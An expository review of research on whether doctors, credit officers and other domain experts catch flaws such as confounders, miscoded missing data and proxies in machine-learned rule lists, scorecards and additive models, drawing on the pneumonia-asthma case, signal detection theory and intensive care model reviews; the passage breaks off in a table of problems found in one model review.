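# Can domain experts catch flaws in machine-discovered decision rules they are asked to approve?

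## What reviewers approve and what can be wrong with it

A decision rule states a condition and what follows from it, such as "if age is over 80 and oxygen is low, treat as high risk". People have long written such rules into clinical guidelines, lending manuals and engineering standards. Algorithms now find many of them in records of past patients, borrowers or machines. Because a learned rule has no human author who can explain the intent behind it, hospitals, banks and manufacturers often ask a doctor, a credit officer or an engineer to approve it before use. This approval is meant to keep out rules that are wrong, unfair or dangerous. Its value depends on how often reviewers notice such rules, which depends on how a rule is presented and what kind of flaw it has.

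### How an algorithm turns records into rules

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, a method that produces a list of plain if-then statements. It starts with decision trees, which sort records by one question at a time, such as whether the patient is under 10 and, if so, whether the respiratory rate is under 30. RuleFit grows hundreds of small trees by boosting, which means that it builds each new tree mainly to correct the earlier trees' errors.

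The method then turns each path from the top of a tree to any point further down into a rule, joining the answers along the way with "and". The path above becomes "age under 10 and respiratory rate under 30", the example given in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), a study of children on ventilators. A tree with six end points produces ten rules, so 500 such trees produce 5,000. Each rule becomes a column in a table, with a 1 for each patient who meets all its conditions and a 0 for everyone else.

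Nobody could review 5,000 rules with care, and most of them repeat one another. The last step is therefore a sparse regression, known as the lasso, which gives each column a weight. The model's score for a patient is

score = a₀ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ

where each r is the 1 or 0 in a rule's column and each a is that rule's weight. The regression chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₖ|)

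The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A rule that adds little to the predictions of the others gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Friedman and Popescu report that this happens to roughly 80 to 90% of the candidates. In the ventilator study, 46 of 96 rules remained. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) applied RuleFit to 24,508 intensive care cases to predict death in hospital and obtained 126 rules, each with three to five variables.

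The procedure keeps a rule if it improves prediction on the available records, without checking why the pattern exists. The rule's weight also depends on which other rules are in the list. Friedman and Popescu point out that several rules about the same variables can weaken or even cancel one another, so their joint effect is visible only in the full equation. A doctor who approves 46 rules one at a time has therefore not quite approved the model, because the doctor has not judged the rules' combined effect.

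Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grades systems by how much of their logic comes from data. At the lowest level, people write the whole rule. At the next, people fix the form and the data supply only the numbers, as in ordinary regression. Higher up, an algorithm selects among parts that people listed in advance, and above that it builds the structure itself, as a tree learner does. At the top, in neural networks, it also constructs the variables. RuleFit builds its conditions from data and then selects among them, so a reviewer cannot assume that a colleague had a reason for choosing the cut-off at age 10.

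### Scorecards, curves, policies and specifications

A scorecard assigns points to each answer and adds them up. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents an algorithm for building scorecards, traces the format back at least to Burgess's work on parole, where a person's criminal history and background determined a score between 0 and 21. In Poretschkin's example of a credit scorecard, a monthly income of up to 3,000 subtracts 4 points and an income of 10,000 or more adds 5. Having no payments 30 to 59 days late adds 8 points, and having two or more subtracts 29. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses an algorithm to choose the points from a small range of whole numbers, such as −5 to 5. If the direction of an effect is known, the developer can rule out points with the wrong sign. This is a simple monotonicity constraint, which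 requires that predicted risk only rise, or only fall, as a variable increases.

An additive model gives each variable a curve instead of points. This curve, called a risk function, shows how the variable raises or lowers predicted risk. For each patient, the model adds up the heights of the curves at that patient's values and converts the sum into a probability. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses a version whose curves follow the data closely enough to contain sudden jumps and spikes, which matter for review. Rule lists, scorecards and additive models are all readable models, meaning that a person can inspect their whole logic. For an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, the reviewer usually gets only a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of what the model did.

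The models above estimate a risk, whereas a treatment policy recommends an action, such as "if blood pressure is still low after two litres of fluid, start a drug that narrows the blood vessels". Algorithms often find policies by reinforcement learning, which Poretschkin describes as optimising decisions for cumulative reward over a sequence of steps rather than for a fixed correct answer in each case. A reviewer therefore has to judge what each action leads to later and whether the reward matches what doctors want.

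A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and engineers often write it in formal logic. "Whenever the door is open, the motor is off" is a specification for a lift. Software can check mathematically whether a design meets the specification, but people have to judge whether the specification captures what the engineers wanted.

### Seven ways in which a rule can be wrong

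The examples below are invented unless a source stands beside them.

Some rules contradict domain knowledge. A lender could object to the rule "If the applicant missed three payments last year, lower the predicted risk of default" just from reading it. The objection suggests that the rule is flawed but doesn't prove it, because experts are sometimes wrong. In the intensive care study by Gennatas and colleagues, clinicians rated some groups of patients over 80 as more likely to die than the records supported.

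A missing condition is harder to find, although it is also a flaw in the rule's text. "If potassium is low, give potassium by drip" is sound for most patients but dangerous for one with failing kidneys, who cannot clear the excess. Nothing in the rule is false, so the reviewer has to think of a patient it does not mention.

Unintended logical consequences arise mostly when several statements are combined. Suppose a specification for an infusion pump contains the clauses "the pump must not start while the alarm is on" and "the alarm is on whenever the flow is zero". Each clause looks prudent, but together they mean the pump can never start, because a stopped pump has no flow and its alarm is therefore on. A reader can discover this without data by combining the clauses, though a program can do that more reliably than a person.

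When miscoded or missing data causes a flaw, the rule's text doesn't show the cause. Suppose a hospital's software enters 70 kg for every patient nobody weighed, and the rule is "if weight is exactly 70 kg, lower the predicted risk". Staff tend not to weigh patients who look well, so the rule predicts correctly in the old records, but it underestimates the risk of a sick patient who really weighs 70 kg.

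Chen and colleagues found real cases where missing values distorted a model's predicted risk. In a pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate because clinicians had assumed it was normal, and the database stored the missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded value between 38 and 125. The additive model drew a flat line across this gap between the abnormal values on either side, which raised the predicted risk for people with a normal pulse. In a second dataset, the blood-oxygen ratio was missing for 60% of patients, mostly healthy ones, and someone had filled in the average, about 323. The risk function dropped sharply at that number, so a patient with a true ratio of 323, whose lungs were impaired, would have looked safe.

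A doctor can see such a bump or dip in the curve but must know how the hospital recorded its data to explain it. Earlier users of the pneumonia dataset had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues wrote a program to search for spikes at the average value, and it flagged 4 of 13 variables, including one whose spike was too faint for the researchers to have spotted by eye. More sophisticated methods of filling gaps in the data distorted the oxygen curve over a wider range, where the distortion is harder to detect. Whether the error does harm also depends on how the hospital records data in the future. If it keeps coding normal heart rates as zero, no patient will fall in the faulty range.

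Poretschkin's lending scorecard raises the same question. An applicant who leaves the income field blank gets 2 points, more than an applicant who states any income up to 7,000. Anyone can see this on the card, but the card doesn't show whether it reflects a real pattern among past borrowers or an accident of how the bank collected its forms.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded or overlooked factor that produces the pattern a rule relies on. "If the blood test took place at 3 a.m., raise the predicted risk" may fit the records well, because nurses order tests at night for patients who worry them. The rule fails once the laboratory moves routine tests to the night shift. The best-known case is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively. In the intensive care data of Gennatas and colleagues, the overlooked factor was a breathing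 tube. Staff could not test the responsiveness of patients with a tube, so the database recorded the lowest possible coma score for them. Of these patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of patients who had a very low score and no tube. A rule about low coma scores therefore mixed two different groups, and the dataset lacked the variable that would have separated them. The classes of flaw overlap in this case, since a coding practice created the confusion and a hidden confounder concealed it.

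Some patterns hold only at one site. "If admitted on a Tuesday, lower the predicted risk" would work in a hospital that schedules its planned operations for Tuesdays. Gennatas and colleagues describe a neural network for chest X-rays that relied partly on marks in the image that identified hospitals with more pneumonia. A rule without any such oddity can also perform worse on new data. Digitale and colleagues report that one rule in the ventilator study picked out a group in which no observation in the training records was followed by successful removal of the breathing tube. The share was 0.2 among held-back patients from the same unit and 0.4 in a second unit. Reviewers could not have found those two numbers by reading the rule, because they came from trying it on other data. The test in the second unit amounted to external validation, which uses data from a place or period that played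 no part in learning the rule.

The last flaw is the proxy, a permitted variable that stands in for another one. Lenders usually keep race and gender out of a scorecard, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes, but a rule such as "if the postcode is on list L, subtract 15 points" can bring race back in. Friedman and Popescu explain that, in general, a variable with no influence of its own becomes useful for prediction when it correlates strongly with an important variable that the model lacks. The reviewer can see the postcode in the rule but needs facts about the population to know who lives there and whether the points track income or race. A familiar proxy like postcode would at least prompt a reviewer to check this, but a combination of shop type, phone model and time of application might not.

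### Approving a rule and checking an output

Reviewers approve a decision rule before it is used, but much of the research on human control of AI is about overseeing systems already in use. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that "human oversight" usually refers to people who watch a system while it runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows results over many cases and may have the system retrained.

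A doctor who checks a single output can observe the patient and notice things that no database contains, such as a pallor or a remark. But one case seldom reveals a pattern such as unfair treatment of a group, which may appear only across hundreds of decisions. A doctor who approves a rule sees the pattern stated in general terms but has no patient to compare it with. Approving rules also takes far less effort, since 126 rules stand in for 24,508 cases, and the clinicians in the ventilator study spent less than 30 seconds on each rule on average. But a flaw the reviewer misses affects every case that meets the rule's condition. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or the absence of a warning instead of checking for oneself, can affect both tasks, but findings about one are only indirect evidence about the other.

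Reviewers can also understand a rule and still miss its flaw. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, the person must notice them, and the person must interpret them correctly. A credit officer may understand the scorecard fully and add up any applicant's points correctly, yet never notice the line for blank incomes. Another may notice it but think it is a sensible allowance. An experiment that asks people to predict a model's output tests their understanding, but doesn't show whether they would have rejected a bad model.

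### Hit rates and false alarms

Detectors are usually scored with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and have since applied to diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) defines a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Applied to rule review, the hit rate is the share of flawed rules that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound rules that the reviewer flags.

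Suppose an algorithm proposes 100 rules and 10 of them are flawed. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20% rejects 6 of the flawed rules and 18 of the 90 sound ones. That leaves 76 approved rules, of which 4, or 5.3%, are flawed. Review has cut the share of flawed rules roughly in half, from 10%, but 18 of the 24 rejected rules were sound.

In general, if p is the share of flawed rules before review, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then the share of flawed rules among those approved is

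p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

When H equals F, this equals p. A reviewer who flags 20% of the flawed rules and 20% of the sound ones rejects 20 rules in all, but the share of flawed rules in the approved set is the same as before review. A high number of rejections is therefore not evidence of good review, and a hit rate is of little use without a false alarm rate.

The two rates usually rise and fall together, because a reviewer who becomes stricter flags more sound rules as well as more flawed ones. Stanislaw and Todorov distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell the two kinds of rule apart, from response bias, which is how readily the person objects. Only better sensitivity raises hits while lowering false alarms. The table shows how the example reviewer's rates change when only the readiness to object varies, with sensitivity held constant under the theory's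 usual assumptions (bell-shaped distributions of equal spread).

| Readiness to object | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flawed rules approved (of 10) | Sound rules rejected (of 90) | Flawed share of approved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 5% | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.7% |
| As in the example | 60% | 20% | 4 | 18 | 5.3% |
| High | 86% | 50% | 1.4 | 45 | 3.0% |

So the same person, with the same knowledge, can approve seven flawed rules or only one, and deadlines and the burden of sending a model back may decide which. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to flag an item. Their eyesight is usually not the problem, so remedies that help them see better would fail.

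These figures give all flawed rules equal weight, although a rule that applies to 40% of patients can do far more damage than one that applies to 1%. Calculating them also requires knowing which rules are flawed. An investigator can usually determine whether a variable is miscoded, but fairness is harder to judge. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people overseeing AI outputs and point out that one must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer's approval of the postcode rule could be a miss under one standard and correct under another.

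## Three views of what expert review can do

Researchers disagree about how well reviewers can tell flawed rules from sound ones, and about what institutions should do if reviewers can't. One group holds that a readable model makes its errors visible, so an informed reader will find them. Critics of human oversight reply that approval mostly creates false confidence, and many of them would rely on testing instead. There is also a case for consulting experts earlier, because they know things that aren't in the data but may judge finished rules poorly. They could state in advance what they expect and limit what the algorithm may learn.

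### Readable rules expose their own errors

The best-known evidence for readable models is the pneumonia case. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each variable a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

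The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules, which was less accurate but produced rules people could read. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a medical background to question that rule. The researchers asked the doctors on the project about it, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

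Treatment was the hidden confounder. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 variables covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but none covering the care that followed. A hospital that relied on the learned rule might have sent people with asthma home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining the network without asthma patients. They still decided against using it on patients, because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have rated them as low risk, and nobody would have known. The researchers instead used readable models such as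 logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 1990s data from 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Its equation has the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of variables

where each f is a risk function and b sets the average. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% probability of death. Adding one point, roughly what the model adds for a fever above 41.5°C, raises that to 23%. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and slightly under 0.85 for two opaque methods, so readability cost no accuracy here.

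The additive model contained the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. In the 2017 account, Caruana names chest pain and heart disease, and believes the 1990s network had also learned these patterns. The rule-learning method had produced no rules about them, so reading its rules had revealed only part of the problem. Inspecting the additive model also revealed the gap in recorded heart rates described earlier.

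Such a model is simple to repair. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so an editor can flatten the asthma curve without shifting the average risk score. A doctor can instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Whether the asthma rule needs repair depends on its use. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs the death rate of asthma patients under the usual care, and the rule predicts that correctly. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the death rate without that care. In the slides of a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unedited model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment. A sign-off therefore means little unless it names the decision the model will inform.

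*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the general argument for readable models. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or income, rather than pixels, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and its formula is secret, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

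Rudin then argues that a post-hoc explanation is no substitute for a readable model. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it could replace that model. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can use different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

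Rudin's last premise is that people will find and debate faults and biases more easily when they can read the model. If COMPAS were readable, for example, a judge could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but reading the results let the team correct the data and some false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. However, that team was building the model and could return to the raw records, which a credit officer who receives a finished scorecard usually can't do.

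### What one celebrated catch proves

The pneumonia case shows that an accurate model can contain a dangerous rule and that a readable format can help people find it. We can't use the case to estimate how often reviewers catch flawed rules, because nobody knows how many the project's members read and accepted. Cases like this are also published because somebody caught the error, and a flawed rule that every reviewer missed goes unreported unless it later does visible harm.

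The asthma rule was also easy to question because it reversed a relationship that most laypeople would expect. A rule that gave asthma the right direction but half its proper weight would have looked fine. The doctors explained the pattern after a researcher asked about it, but this doesn't show whether they would have objected to it in a list of a hundred rules, at under 30 seconds each.

The 1990s team could read the logistic regression's weights, and the researchers found the asthma error there. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team did not recognise the problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease. They don't report whether the old regression contained those patterns. If it did, the team missed the errors even though it could read the weights, which raises a further doubt about expert review.

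Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains the additional patterns, but they recommend further investigation before anyone edits the curves. They also warn against reading any curve as causal, since adding or removing variables and retraining the model would change the curve's shape. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 67, which may reflect retirement and a change of insurance, or may be a quirk of the sample. A readable model lets a reviewer raise such questions, but the reviewer needs other evidence to answer them.

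### Approval gives false assurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to correct an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption that Green argues most research contradicts. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also cites a more favourable evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny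 County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

If oversight fails, requiring it can make matters worse, because officials become willing to adopt tools they would otherwise distrust. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

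Oversight can also shift blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the vendors and the police chief faulted the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Sign-off could do the same in a hospital. If a model harms patients, the doctor who approved it is an obvious person to blame, even if the vendor chose the data and management set the deadline.

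Green's evidence bears only indirectly on sign-off, because it concerns people who check individual predictions. But Green's proposed remedy is a form of advance approval. An agency would have to write a report justifying the use of an algorithm for the decision and giving evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. The approvers would judge evidence about how people and the algorithm perform together, and would not have to find errors by reading its rules.

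In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a related argument about opaque medical models. Post-hoc explanations typically come from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the model's predictions, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Users may wrongly believe they now understand how the model works, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different one.

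Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They compare this with drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a medicine, but they can reasonably trust it because a regulator and other experts have examined the evidence. Babic and colleagues would still accept some loss of accuracy for a readable model in a system that rations dialysis machines, because fairness requires that the procedure be clear in advance.

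The philosopher Alex John London makes a broader case for tested accuracy, which Grote (2023) sets out and criticises in *The Allure of Simplicity*. London argues that medicine often doesn't know why treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Because learning algorithms find associations and not causes, he argues, a causal story about a model's output is often misleading, and medicine can already evaluate treatments better with randomized trials. A doctor who reads a learned rule and finds it sensible is offering an expert opinion, which, Grote adds, evidence-based medicine ranks at the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence.

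On this view, the lesson of the asthma case is that a model should be used only for tasks it has been tested on. The pneumonia models predicted deaths under the care that hospitals gave, and no one had shown that they could be used to decide whom to send home. Flattening the asthma curve doesn't solve this, because treatment affected other patients' outcomes too. A reviewer who fixes the one odd-looking rule may then trust the rest of the model too much.

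### What testing can miss

The main reply is that testing can't reveal a confounder that all the test data share. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 30% die if they stay at home, and that hospitals send 95% of them to intensive care. (These figures are invented.) The death rate in the records is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

If 10% of other patients die, a model will correctly learn that people with asthma are at lower risk. Tests on held-back patients from the same hospital will confirm this, as will external validation at a second hospital that also sends people with asthma to intensive care. The model predicts the 6.25% death rate of asthma patients under usual care, but the decision to send someone home depends on the 30% death rate without intensive care, which the tests barely measure. In the talk slides, Caruana notes that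 models score higher on the test data for learning such patterns, so choosing the most accurate model gives no protection.

This reply holds against tests on stored records, but a randomized trial of the model in use, the kind of test London prefers, would be different. If some doctors followed the model and others didn't, the harm would show up among the patients sent home. But some of those patients would die, and the result could still mislead. In the invented example, if 4% of the patients have asthma, sending all of them home raises the overall death rate by 0.95 percentage points. An improvement of one point elsewhere would hide this increase unless somebody thought to examine asthma patients separately, which again takes medical knowledge.

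Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, argue for using both explanation and testing. They say that trials are slow and expensive, and that developers already discard the vast majority of models before trials because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. If so, this is expert review on a large scale. But they give no figures for how many of the discarded models were flawed, and a model can look implausible because it has found something new. Without knowing how often developers discard sound models, it is hard to say whether this filter helps.

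Grote raises a different objection to London: the effect of a drug usually carries over from a trial to ordinary hospitals better than the accuracy of a model does. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Grote also cites models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many of them relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who learned this would know at once that the models might fail elsewhere.

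Grote concludes, with caveats, that models built to be readable are the most promising option. Researchers still need to show that such models reduce diagnostic errors, and for some tasks they may be less accurate than opaque ones. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so it can be hard for anyone to say whether a variable is causal or spurious. This limits the claim that readable rules expose their own errors, because experts can recognise an error only where medical knowledge or common sense already provides the answer. Grote also mentions research in which people missed faults in quite simple readable models because they had too much information to take in.

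The dispute continues. Blackman's review of the arguments finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Experts should supply knowledge before they see the rule

Collecting what experts know before training a model might be more reliable than waiting for someone to question an odd rule. The pneumonia doctors already knew why asthma patients survived, but the project used that knowledge only because a researcher noticed an odd rule and asked about it. The proposal accepts that experts know things that are missing from the data, as Caruana's account shows, and that they are poor approvers, as Green argues. No author discussed here defends the whole proposal, but several supply parts of it.

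Green explains why approving may be the wrong task. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it, although judging a prediction is harder than making one. Algorithms also shift people's attention, often without their realising it. In simulated court cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than other considerations. Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and cites studies in which this helped. Those studies concerned individual predictions, but expert-augmented machine learning, the method behind the ventilator and intensive care studies described earlier, follows a similar order when experts assess rules.

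Blind elicitation could have been very simple for the pneumonia model. The researchers could have asked several doctors whether each of the 46 variables raises or lowers the risk of death, then used a program to list every curve that ran the other way. The doctors would presumably have said that asthma, chronic lung disease, chest pain and heart disease all raise it. The program would have flagged all four in the additive model, including the ones the 1990s project missed, without anyone having to spot them in a long list. It would also have flagged any genuine discoveries, so someone would still have had to work out which surprises were errors.

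Experts can also limit what the algorithm learns, and Rudin counts such limits among the features that can make a model interpretable. One example is a monotonicity constraint, which can require that predicted risk never fall as age rises. In the additive model, predicted risk fell above age 100, probably because the data contained so few patients of that age. Caruana's slides show how to repair this with a monotonicity constraint, by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. If three successive age groups of equal size have risk scores of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, the last two both become 0.30.

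Constraints can work for images too. Grote describes a neural network for mammograms. Expert radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the picture. The finished model had an AUC about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it's unclear how an unconstrained network would have performed, so we can't tell how much the radiologists' guidance helped or hurt performance.

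The pneumonia data provide some evidence that expert guidance can reduce accuracy. In the 1990s, doctors divided each continuous variable into ranges that made clinical sense, such as ages 55 to 63 and 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its advantage over logistic regression.

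Caruana's slides also recommend a different order, in which developers keep suspect variables in the model, let it become "as biased as it can be", and edit it afterwards. One reason to do so is that, as Friedman and Popescu point out, a variable can become useful for prediction by standing in for another. If a developer deletes asthma from the data, or forces its curve upward during training, the algorithm may attribute the lower death rate to something related, such as wheezing, and the error would be harder to recognise. An unconstrained model at least shows the pattern as an effect of asthma, although someone still has to notice it.

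A mistaken expectation is also harder to detect once a constraint builds it into the model. Clinicians in the intensive care study overestimated the danger to some patients over 80, and a constraint based on their view would have prevented the data from correcting it. Even a correct constraint fits only one use. Forcing asthma to raise the predicted risk would help the hospital decide whom to admit but give the insurer wrong figures.

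### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can investigate:

- When experts can read a model's whole logic, what share of its known flaws do they flag, and how many sound rules do they reject along with them? Caruana and Rudin need a clear gap between the two rates.
- Do rules that experts find plausible hold up better on new data than rules they find strange? If they don't, reviewers may be selecting for familiarity.
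- Do explanations of opaque models help clinicians notice that a model is biased, or do they mainly make them more confident? Some experiments have tested this with deliberately biased models.
- Does the poor record of people who check individual outputs carry over to people who approve rules in advance, with more time and no patient waiting?
- Do experts who state their expectations first catch more errors than experts who see the learned rule straight away, and are their expectations accurate enough to build into a model?
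- How many serious flaws resemble the asthma rule, in that every available test set would confirm them, and how many would ordinary external validation reveal?

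## Whether experts find flaws in rules they can read in full

Researchers usually test readable models by checking whether people can read them. They show a chart or formula, ask what the model predicts in a given case, and count the correct answers. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), for example, 25 volunteers, from novices to experts in machine learning, tried out a new kind of additive model and answered five warm-up questions each, 83.2% of them correctly. Some studies go further and ask readers for a verdict on the model, or give them a model with known faults.

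### Doctors who read the curves well and disagreed about them

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, simulated a model review with twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany. Their additive model predicted death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Its 68 risk functions were shown as 34 curves for single variables and 34 coloured maps, each for the joint effect of two variables. The researchers chose eight of these functions, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about the method, then filled in a questionnaire.

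For each function, the doctors first read off the risk at a given value and found a value with a given risk. They got 91% of these right. They then judged three to five yes-or-no statements about the function's shape, and 83% of their 360 answers were correct. Guessing would get 50% right, so a group would score 83% if it knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

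One statement was that the model gives a lower risk at 35 breaths a minute than at 30. A doctor can judge this correctly without wondering why a patient who breathes faster should be safer. None of the statements was about whether the curve was medically right, and the doctors read the contradictory functions about as accurately as the others. The 83% therefore measures comprehension and can't be used as the rate at which doctors catch flaws.

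The questionnaire also asked whether the doctor would include the function in the model, the decision that matters for sign-off. The doctors' answers agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The four medical specialists read the functions most accurately, with no mistakes on the first two tasks and 89% correct on the statements, but their alpha was −0.06.

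Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only functions that matched their medical knowledge. In signal detection terms, this is a difference in response bias. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the doctors had agreed on which functions were worst, those functions would have been rejected more often than the rest, and alpha would have been clearly above zero unless most doctors accepted everything or nothing.

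The four contradictory functions resemble a small set of planted flaws. The researchers don't report how often the doctors rejected them, but the low agreement limits how well the doctors can have told them from the other four. If H is the share of contradictory functions rejected, F the share of the others rejected, and m the average of the two, then approximately

alpha ≥ (H − F)² / [4m(1 − m)]

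The denominator is never greater than 1, so the gap between H and F can't be much larger than the square root of alpha. That is 10 percentage points for an alpha of 0.01, and 32 points for 0.10, the upper end of alpha's confidence interval. This limit is rough because it rests on only eight functions and twelve doctors, but it leaves little room for the clear gap that Caruana and Rudin's argument requires.

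The labels were also uncertain, because the researchers found it hard to decide whether some functions contradicted medical knowledge. To keep the task simple, they left out the histograms that show how many patients each part of a curve is based on. When the Münster group later reviewed its own model, histograms led to its best catch.

### Eighty-five risk functions in four hours

That later model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues trained it on 15,589 stays at the Münster hospital between 2006 and 2019, 5.7% of which were followed by such a return or death (*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, 2022). A program reduced 1,423 candidate curves to the 80 most useful and added five two-variable maps.

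Three people inspected all 85 functions: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for. They discussed what each function showed, noted any problems, and removed the function only if a problem was clear and affected a range of values that many patients had. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per function, which is at least six times as long as the clinicians in the ventilator study spent on each rule.

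The team passed 52 functions without objection, kept 15 despite a problem and removed 18. The table shows the problems the team recorded. A function can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Functions with the problem | Functions removed because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Contains an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
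| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

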